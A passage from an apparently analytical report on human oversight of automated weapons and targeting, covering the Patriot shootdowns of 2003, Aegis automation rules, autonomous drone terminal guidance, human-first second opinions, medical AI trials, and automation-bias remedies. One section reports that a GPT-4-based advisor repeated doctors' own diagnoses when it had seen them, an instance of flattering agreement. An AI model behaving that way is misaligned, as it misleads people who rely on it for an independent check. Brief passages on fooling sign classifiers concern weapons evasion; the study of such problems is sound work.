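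The operator takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to work out that the object is a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, and 4 to cancel the launch. She finishes in 24 seconds, within the 30 she has before the interceptor launches. If another alert occupies her for the first 10 seconds, she needs 34, and the interceptor launches before she can cancel it.

She may still be able to destroy the interceptor in flight. At 1,000 metres per second, it reaches the fighter after 8 seconds, which extends her window to 38 seconds. But if the object approaches at 750 metres per second, she has only about 3 seconds before launch and 6 afterwards. Even a person paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Nine seconds is enough time to react, but the officer needs 15 to work out what the object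 is.

The ship could delay firing to give her more time, but each extra second brings a real missile 250 metres closer, or 750 if it is fast, and reduces the chance of a second shot if the first misses.

Supervisors also have to decide when they know enough to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this problem with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using rules for a future air traffic system in which controllers would handle only exceptions. They call it the dilemma of management by exception. A supervisor who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for more may leave too little time to act.

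### Consent and exception in the cockpit

In aviation research, "management by consent" corresponds to authorisation and "management by exception" to supervision with veto. Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation management strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when a task was less critical. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point.

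Having to consent to the automation's actions protected pilots less than they might have hoped. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Every descent contained a conflict, because either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop what the machine proposed. They were particularly bad at noticing when the automation had mishandled a clearance.

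The experiment tested only consent, so it can't show how much worse exception would have been. If a pilot looks at a proposal and sees nothing wrong with it, the machine goes ahead under either arrangement. If the pilot doesn't answer, the machine goes ahead only under exception.

Suppose a ship's system raises 100 alerts, and the officer always judges correctly but answers only 80 in time.

| What the alerts really are | Authorisation | Supervision with veto |
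|---|---|---|
| 90 missiles, 10 friendly aircraft | Fires at 72 missiles and no aircraft | Fires at 90 missiles and 2 aircraft |
| 10 missiles, 90 friendly aircraft | Fires at 8 missiles and no aircraft | Fires at 10 missiles and 18 aircraft |

In the first row, the veto stops 18 more missiles but shoots down two aircraft, which a captain might accept. In the second, it stops two more missiles and shoots down 18 aircraft. Whether the machine should attack when the operator doesn't respond therefore depends heavily on what other aircraft are in the area. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when almost no time remains.

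Supervising can also slow people down. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system that later failed. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. The main cause seems to have been a shift from actively doing the task to passively watching it. The later meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues is consistent with this. In the frigate example, if passive watching lengthened the time the officer needs to understand the situation from 15 seconds to 25, she would miss the 30-second window even if nothing distracted her.

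### Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot's semi-automatic mode is a form of authorisation, and its automatic mode is supervision with veto. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the system from the late 1970s and led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the shootdowns of 2003.

An engineer on the Patriot project said that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to confuse one object with another, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for step-by-step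 human control. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this reliance. Twelve years later, a specialist from the team that investigated the shootdowns told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Patriot crews see the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew sent an electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, received no reply and launched, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

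The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory causes:

- The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display.
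- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace.
- Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. The two times may be counted from different moments, but they suggest different remedies. A trained crew could have used a minute to ask the neighbouring battery about the track. If they had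 only ten seconds, better training could have achieved little, and narrower criteria or safer flight routes would have been needed to protect the aircraft.

It is also unclear which mode Patriot was in. Hawley blames the Army's faith in the automatic mode for both shootdowns. But the British inquiry says that the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong track. If that was true of the Tornado, the arrangement was authorisation, and it failed for much the same reason a veto would have, which is that the crew believed the icon.

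### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired an interceptor, which searched for the nonexistent missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

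Nobody had knowingly approved an attack. The order gave the machine permission to fire, but the person who gave it thought the decision to attack was still to come. A display warning that "ready means fire", or a separate command for each step, might have saved the pilot.

US Central Command's inquiry gave a simpler account, finding that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary gave no further detail. Ricks (2004) notes in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

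### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not destroying the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was unfair and had judged the director with hindsight. The director had only the few seconds of the interceptor's flight to discover that the system was wrong about what was in the air and that the order had launched a missile.

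The Army's board also criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air. Hawley's 2007 report adds that a series of pre-war tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but that operator training did not reflect these findings.

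The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, emphasised how many friendly aircraft there were. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, so a crew could have watched friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing a mistake. Yet two of the 11 targets that American Patriots engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The low rate per sortie explains why crews trusted the system, but the share of engaged targets that were friendly matters more to an operator whose system is about to fire. Iraq in 2003 was an extreme version of the second row in the table of alerts above, but the operating procedure was designed for the first row.

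### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defence. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

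The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, repairs to the identification system and safe return corridors for aircraft. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught operators to query the system's classifications. It also tried a coordination centre in the battalion command post, similar to the one on Aegis cruisers, because it had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement. But Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" in an operational test of the new arrangement and new software. He blamed much of this on poor training before the test. Ten years later he wrote that training times had not increased substantially and that crews still rotated out before they became proficient.

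The general who requested the vigilance study had described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to think that it was in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably.

### How the Navy uses Aegis

Aegis and Patriot have similar automatic functions and differ more in how the Navy and the Army use them. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help identify a radar track on an Aegis ship, and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The crew can also switch on each of Aegis's automation rules separately. One rule sends identification queries within a chosen area, another labels tracks, another alerts the crew to threats so that they can fire manually, and another, Auto-Special, fires automatically. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode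 was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the identification equipment could easily malfunction. It advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at any contact that failed to answer. Such independent verification might have saved the Tornado. But if time was short, the manual told sailors to assume the contact was an enemy. A Navy crew with ten seconds to decide about a Tornado that wasn't answering might therefore have fired, as the Army crew did.

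The Navy's record does not settle which approach is safer. The Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification and killed far more people than died in the two Patriot shootdowns combined. But these are rare events that happened under very different conditions, so a count of them is weak evidence about the rate of error. The Navy's practice of switching on one function at a time does at least let a crew automate the steps that save them time and keep the ones they do better.

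### The case for delegation

If supervisors often can't intervene in time, it may be more honest to admit this and focus on setting limits beforehand. Against fast missiles, the frigate's officer has no useful veto. Even Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a large salvo, where operators who distrust the system and keep interfering could let missiles through.

Jamming is another reason to let a munition attack without waiting for human approval. A munition that needs permission by radio is useless if the enemy blocks the signal, and a rule to abort whenever the link fails would give the enemy an easy defence. Work notes that a data link could have made the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System safer but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

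Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that testing a weapon beforehand may control its behaviour better than a hurried approval does. She contrasts two American mistakes. In 1994, F-15 pilots over northern Iraq, under time pressure and with the targets in front of them, misidentified two US Army helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had faulty maps and their review missed the error. The crew who released the bomb were in a poor position to correct an error made long before.

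Cummings therefore proposes "meaningful human certification" at two points. A senior person certifies that the target is legitimate and specifies under what conditions. Engineers then have to show through rigorous testing that the weapon finds and attacks such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought that no weapon relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets was close to meeting it, and that engineers did not know how to test one for errors. If such a weapon ever met the standard, she argues, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

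Certification is difficult when errors are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles less than once in 20,000 passes, testers need about 60,000 passes without a mistake (roughly three divided by the error rate). The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Testing also helps only if someone acts on the failures it reveals. The Army's tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications, but the Army went to war with the problem uncorrected.

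The Tomahawk strike on the school at Minab shows a different weakness. The error lay in the choice of target, her first point of certification, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the missiles missed their coordinates. She concedes that people make mistakes at that point but says that the line of accountability is clear. That is hard to say of Minab while the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

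### What limits cannot foresee

A weapon's preset limits depend on a forecast of where the target will be, and that forecast becomes less accurate with time. The Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's predicted position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large. Each minute of delay therefore enlarges the area a commander must let a munition search for a mobile target, and puts more bystanders inside it.

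Limits on target type don't account for the target's surroundings. The munition's library may distinguish a rocket launcher from a lorry, but it contains nothing about a family that has stopped beside the launcher to mend a tyre. The commander can add a condition, such as breaking off if the sensor detects people within fifty metres, but the software must then recognise people as reliably as it recognises launchers, and an enemy could prevent attacks by parking launchers next to a crowd. She also has to estimate civilian harm without knowing where or when the attack will happen. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to control at the planning stage applies fully here.

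Delegation is easiest to defend where a commander can predict who will be present, as with submarines in deep water or missiles flying at a warship. In a town, she would have to shrink the area and the duration until she was almost choosing the target herself. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted by Work, helps a little by requiring the weapon to finish within a time that matches the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. If its communications link is jammed, the weapon can't ask and has to stop.

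### Drones that finish the attack

Many Ukrainian attack drones make the last part of their flight without a pilot. The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Onboard software then follows the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if jamming or a hill cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the rate of successful engagements from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This rate covers only whether drones reach the targets their pilots chose, so it doesn't show how often the pilots chose well.

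Under the American definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a human selected the target before the software took over. The delegation is also very narrow, covering only one vehicle and the last stretch of the flight. A drone that covers its final 500 metres at 25 metres per second flies without human control for 20 seconds. Someone could run into its path in that time, and with the link gone the pilot could not call it off. But the same is true of a fire-and-forget missile, and the pilot has seen the target far more recently than a commander who sends a munition to search for forty minutes.

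The classification becomes doubtful if the software loses the vehicle behind smoke and then locks on to a similar one, because the drone, rather than the pilot, has then selected the target. Designers can prevent this by having the drone abort whenever it loses its lock, although it will then miss more often.

The boundary is also vague for groups of targets. The American directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if a human selected a "specific target group". Work places the air-dropped CBU-105 in this category. It releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each submunition picks its own target within an area of about 460 by 150 metres. A pilot who marks a column of tanks and lets the drone pick one has arguably also selected a specific target group. If he marks a wood where he believes there are tanks, he has selected a place to search, and the drone will select the target.

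## The human judges first and the machine checks

The duty officer who saw "launcher, 91 per cent" had only the software's answer to react to. If the machine had been the checker, the officer would have had to name the object first, and the software would then have checked that judgement for errors.

### Critique, second opinion and block

Suppose an analyst believes that a two-storey building at the edge of a town stores rockets, and she proposes to bomb it at noon. Software could check her work in three ways.

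In a *critique*, the software comments on her plan but does not propose a target or plan of its own. It might point out that her newest photograph is four years old, that a register lists a clinic next door, or that a market across the street opens at eleven.

For a *second opinion*, the software also classifies the building, but only after she has committed to an answer. If it returns "school, 70 per cent", she knows one of them is wrong, but not which one.

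A *block* can stop or delay an attack but never start one. For example, if an approaching bomb's camera detects a red cross on the target's roof, the bomb steers into an empty field.

Software needs the analyst's plan in order to critique it, whereas a second opinion is most useful when the software produces it without access to her answer. A critique can also work with limited knowledge. Software with data on clinics but none on rockets can still warn her about the clinic. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a report for Canada's defence research agency, contrasts critiquing programs with expert systems, which compute a complete solution. Users of an expert system have to accept or reject an answer that they had no part in producing and may not understand. People asked to authorise a machine's decision are in a similar position. Irandoust wrote the report as groundwork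 for software that would critique military courses of action.

### Why the order should matter

When an analyst commits to an answer before seeing the machine's, the army gets a second piece of evidence. If she sees the machine's answer first, hers may partly repeat it.

Suppose a person working alone would classify 80 of 100 buildings correctly as military or civilian, the software classifies 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that if she sees the software's answer first, she adopts it in half the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed.

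| Out of 100 buildings | She judges first | She sees the software's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 81 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| They disagree | 26 | 13 |

Seeing the software's answer before she judges improves her own accuracy from 80 to 85, but it also raises the number of buildings that both get wrong from two to six. Those errors remain even if the army investigates every disagreement and always finds the truth, because nobody has a reason to look again at buildings where she and the software agree.

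The advantage depends on that investigation. An army with no time to investigate could follow the software and would be right 90 times in either column. The advantage also disappears if the analyst and the software share a source, since both would repeat an outdated entry like the one behind the Minab strike.

Recording people's judgements before they see the advice also makes it possible to measure how much they rely on it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, used this order to compare people's first and final answers. An army that kept both answers could measure its analysts' reliance from their ordinary work.

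### What people do with a second opinion

No military experiment seems to have compared having the human judge first with having the machine judge first. The West Point and drone experiments tested only the human-first order, and many people still gave up correct answers. The closest evidence comes from medicine.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and a list of 33 possible findings for each X-ray. Eleven saw an AI's answers together with the image, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the answers. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding for which its confidence was at least 60 per cent.

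Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings just above that threshold and only 20 per cent of those just below it. For radiologists who had judged first, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent. The triangle therefore seems to have influenced them less when they had already made their own judgement.

This independence did little to improve accuracy. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was right, they were right slightly less often than the others (94 against 96 per cent). Overall accuracy was 90 per cent for those who judged first and 91 per cent for the others, while the AI alone reached 94 per cent.

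The radiologists who judged first also rarely changed their answers, even when the AI disagreed. Of their 10,560 answers, they changed only 70, or about 5 per cent of those the AI disputed. Their final answers still differed from the AI's in about 11 per cent of cases. Since one side is right in every such disagreement, and the AI was four percentage points more accurate overall, it must have been right in about 7.5 of those 11, or roughly two times in three. This assumes that the majority vote of earlier radiologists, which served as the truth, was correct.

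They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This casts doubt on the calculation above, which assumed that disagreement leads to investigation. An army would probably have to require an investigation when the human and the machine disagree.

The AI in that study was an image classifier that gave a number and a triangle. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a customised GPT-4, a language model that could give reasons for its answers. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases each. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first, then received the AI's assessment and a comparison of it with their own.

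| | AI from the start | AI after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% (75% before the AI's assessment) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. But the group that had the AI from the start scored 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference was significant.

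Unlike the radiologists, these doctors often revised their work. After they saw the AI's assessment, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so almost one in five of the changed scores went down. The doctors may have been more willing to revise because the AI gave reasons, or because adding a diagnosis to a list is easier than reversing a yes-or-no answer.

The second opinion was also less independent than its designers intended. Doctors pasted their initial answers into the system with the case, and the system was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three diagnoses from a doctor who had worked on the same case 48 per cent of the time when it had seen that doctor's answers, but only 3 per cent of the time when it hadn't. Everett and colleagues link this to language models' tendency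 to agree with their users.

In the earlier example, such a model might return "rocket store" because the analyst had written "rocket store", and she would mistake its agreement for confirmation. The remedy is to have the software record its answer before it receives hers, or to run the classification on a copy of the model that never receives hers. Telling the model to ignore her answer evidently isn't enough.

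Answering first took the doctors about a minute longer per case. The difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 per cent, when Everett and colleagues left out six participants who had not followed the instructions. Fogliato and colleagues found no extra time. In targeting, investigating disagreements would probably add more time than answering first. If each disagreement takes an hour, the analyst who judges first creates 26 hours of work per 100 buildings, twice as much as if she had seen the software's answer first.

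### Comments while the work is under way

Software that critiques people's decisions has a longer record than second opinions from language models. Guerlain and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, tested software that warned hospital technologists of apparent mistakes as they identified antibodies in patients' blood. Technologists who received the warnings made fewer errors than those who used the same software with the warnings switched off. In weapons control, Cowen and Williams claim that making users critique, ask what-if questions and plan for contingencies will greatly reduce automation bias, but they report no experiment.

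The largest recent test took place in 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI Consult, a program that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and comments on them. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell signals advice, and a red pop-up marks a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda randomly gave the program to about half of its clinicians, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Outside doctors rated a sample of records without knowing which group they came from. They found that clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, which amounts to one treatment error avoided in about every 14 visits. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult used, funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote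 the paper.

In the program's first month, clinicians who were shown red alerts left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda's reviewers had found the alerts generally sound. Clinicians began to act on more of them after coaching, praise for good use and individual comparisons with their peers.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and felt awkward taking it back. The final version ran as soon as the clinician finished a section of the notes. A targeting staff might be at least as reluctant to reopen a plan after a general had approved it, so a critique of the noon bombing should reach the analyst while she is still drafting.

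A later randomised trial of AI Consult casts doubt on how much the better decisions helped patients. The trial assigned 52 clinicians to use the program and 51 to work without it, according to ReachMD. epocrates reports that, among their 9,691 patients, those whose clinician had the program received more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of these patients and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference that was not significant. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) also reports better decisions without a significant change in short-term outcomes.

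Only about 200 treatments failed in the whole trial, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its result is still a reason not to judge a targeting check solely by how complete it makes the target files. The army would also need to know whether fewer strikes hit the wrong building.

### How far the medical results carry over

The medical studies resemble deliberate targeting in that trained professionals judged incomplete evidence and had time to do so. They usually had several minutes for each case, and an analyst who nominates a building may have hours. The results are a poor guide for a Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide, because the crew has no time to record an answer and then compare it with the machine's.

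The size of the effects probably won't carry over to targeting, because it depends on how accurate the software is, how accurate people are without it and how often both make the same mistakes, all of which could differ. An enemy may also try to fool the software by hiding rockets in an ordinary house, whereas dogs and patients don't try to fool a classifier that reads their X-rays. The behaviour seems more likely to carry over, because people in several quite different settings cling to their first answers, abandon good ones and ignore correct alerts.

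Armed forces may also adopt this order because it reassures the public, whether or not it prevents errors. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that, in an experiment with written scenarios, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician made an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. The experiment measured trust, not accuracy. Citizens might similarly trust a targeting process more if the analyst judged first, even if the analyst then ignored every warning from the machine.

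### Comparing nominations with public maps

Some targeting experts hope for a simpler critique, in which a machine compares nominations with public maps and flags suspect ones for a human to review. NDTV reports a related idea in the revised Pentagon doctrine, that AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate what they show. Public maps usually come from outside the military database, so they can provide independent verification. Comparing three sensors with one another may confirm that they all show the same building without revealing that it is now a school.

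Suppose that 20 of 1,000 nominated buildings are civilian, and that the comparison flags 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. It will produce 16 correct flags and 49 false ones. Because about three-quarters of the flags will be false, reviewers may start to dismiss them, as the clinicians did.

The 935 buildings without a flag include four errors, so the risk for each has fallen from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The lack of a flag is evidence that a nomination is correct, but analysts who treat it as approval may become careless. If they nominate 60 civilian buildings instead of 20, the comparison misses 12. That is still fewer than the 20 errors that would remain with no comparison, and on these figures the analysts' errors would have to increase fivefold to cancel the benefit, provided that reviewers act on every correct flag.

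These figures also assume that the map has data on each building. In a village that nobody has mapped in detail, the absence of a flag gives no information about a building. The software therefore needs a separate message for "no record found". Penda added its green tick because clinicians otherwise waited in case an alert was coming. Targeting software should show a green tick only if it has found a record to check against.

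Maps also won't show families who moved into an empty warehouse last week. Looking up one building after another on a public website could reveal the target list to the site's owner, so an army would want its own copy of the map and would have to update it regularly. An enemy could label an ammunition store as a kindergarten. That would only prompt a review, though a thousand false labels could overwhelm the reviewers.

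### Weapons that refuse protected targets

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose building a block into the weapon. Their "MinAI" (for minimally just AI) would recognise protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites and signals of surrender, and abort an ordered strike if it unexpectedly found one. Designers could also load the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites into the weapon. Such a list might have stopped the strike at Minab, but only if the people compiling it had used newer records than the targeting staff did.

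They contrast this with the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. The governor evaluates proposed lethal actions against the law of war and the rules of engagement, including proportionality, and Galliott and Scholz think such complex reasoning is more likely to introduce fatal errors. MinAI needs only a short list of things not to hit. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, an article by Grimal and Pollard, considers a broader kind of refusal, in which a machine would disobey orders that appeared manifestly unlawful. Such a machine would need legal judgement much closer to the governor's.

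The best argument for MinAI is that its failures seem fairly harmless. If the weapon misses a red cross, it carries out the strike a human had already ordered. If it detects one that isn't there, it spares a lawful target. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, notes that the law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so sparing one doesn't usually break the law.

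This argument is mostly right, but false blocks can also get people killed. If a block leaves a rocket store intact, its rockets may kill people at the depot the next day. A diverted bomb also has to land somewhere, and there may be no empty field. And a commander who trusts the block may order strikes that she would otherwise have examined more closely.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ordered strikes would hit something that displays a protected sign. A block that detects nine of the ten signs and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the other strikes would prevent nine wrongful attacks and about ten lawful ones. Most people would accept that. If it wrongly stopped 5 per cent, it would prevent about 50 lawful attacks, or between five and six for each wrongful attack prevented. That might still be acceptable to protect a hospital, but commanders would be under pressure to switch the block off.

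### False signs and overrides

An enemy who knows about the block can paint a red cross on the rocket store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the law of war forbids, and that comparing such sites with the Red Cross's own information would expose false ones. They also limit the block to *unexpected* signs, so if targeting staff have established that a cross is false, they can set the weapon to treat it as expected. This doesn't help if someone unrolls a false sign on the roof while the bomb is in the air.

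An attacker might also alter a sign so that software misreads it but people don't. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which marks resembling wear made a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Another team found that software that first locates a sign in the whole scene still recognised the altered signs, and Galliott and Scholz conclude that more research is necessary. They would publish MinAI's code and data so that researchers can find and repair such weaknesses, but the enemy could study the same material and find them first.

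Telling the weapon to expect a sign is in effect an override, so it matters who may do it. If the officer who ordered the strike can dismiss the block with one key, officers may start doing so out of habit, as people do with other pop-up warnings. But if nobody can dismiss it, an enemy could protect all its rocket stores by painting the sign on them. A reasonable compromise is to require approval from someone who did not order the strike, has seen recent images and records a reason. Galliott and Scholz would have the system log each refusal for later review, and the same log could record the overrides.

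Allowing an override in flight would often defeat the purpose. With five seconds to impact, a second officer could do little more than trust the first. If the target is a building, the weapon should abort, since the building will still be there after someone has examined the sign. A false block then wastes a bomb and perhaps a day. A mobile launcher may be gone within minutes, so commanders will press hardest for a quick override when they have the least time to check whether the sign is real.

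## Display, training and workload measures that reduce automation bias

Whichever arrangement an army chooses, it can change what reviewers see on screen, how they train and how many cases they handle. Researchers have proposed many such measures but tested fewer. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly offered remedies as recommendations or design principles and did not synthesize evidence on how well the remedies work. Individual experiments exist, but most took place outside the military.

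### Accepting less advice or judging it better

A measure can reduce automation bias without helping an army much. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a machine makes 100 nominations, 90 of them right, and that a reviewer accepts nine in ten of both the right and the wrong ones. The army tries two remedies, a stern warning that the software makes mistakes and a recent photograph beside each nomination.

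| | Right nominations accepted, out of 90 | Wrong nominations accepted, out of 10 | Wrong share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| With the warning | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| With the photograph | 72 | 5 | 6.5% |

The warning and the photograph both cut the number of wrong strikes from nine to five. But the warning lowers the reviewer's *acceptance* of advice in general, so she also rejects half of the valid targets, and a tenth of the strikes still hit the wrong thing. It replaces her automation bias with algorithm aversion. The photograph improves her *discrimination*, meaning her ability to tell right advice from wrong.

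The two remedies would score the same in an experiment that tested only wrong advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, systematically reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that automation bias was usually measured this way, as agreement with wrong recommendations. Researchers call the real goal "appropriate reliance" but define and measure it in different ways, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews.

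### Confidence displays

A confidence figure can show reviewers where errors are most likely. Suppose the software marks 80 nominations as 95 per cent certain and 20 as 70 per cent certain. If the figures are accurate, four of the first group and six of the second are wrong. Suppose a reviewer has time to examine 20 nominations closely and catches 80 per cent of the errors in those. She catches about five errors if she examines the 20 less certain nominations, but one or two if she picks 20 at random.

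This works only if the confidence figures are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80 per cent of the cases marked 80 per cent are correct. An army can test this by grouping past nominations by their confidence figure and comparing each group with what investigators found on the ground. The test needs many cases, because with 100 nominations marked 80 per cent, chance alone could easily produce anything from 72 to 88 correct ones. The army also seldom learns the truth about targets it decided not to strike.

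Calibration can fail when conditions change. If the enemy introduces decoys and only 70 per cent of the 80 nominations marked 95 per cent are now right, 24 of them are wrong, but the reviewer is spending her time on the other 20. Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for choosing which nominations to check, as when the software marks every nomination 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten.

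There is little evidence that people make good use of confidence figures. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than people who saw only its explanations. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 160 undergraduates managed simulated uninhabited vehicles, and feedback meant to match their trust to the system's accuracy did not help them. An army might therefore do better to use the figures to send doubtful nominations to a slower review, whether or not anyone reads them.

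### Explanations

An explanation should help when it exposes a bad reason. If the software highlights a barn's gutter as the feature that made it report a launcher, the officer can see the mistake at once. But if it highlights an irrigation pipe on a truck, he sees a long tube where he expects a launcher to have one, and the wrong label may become more convincing.

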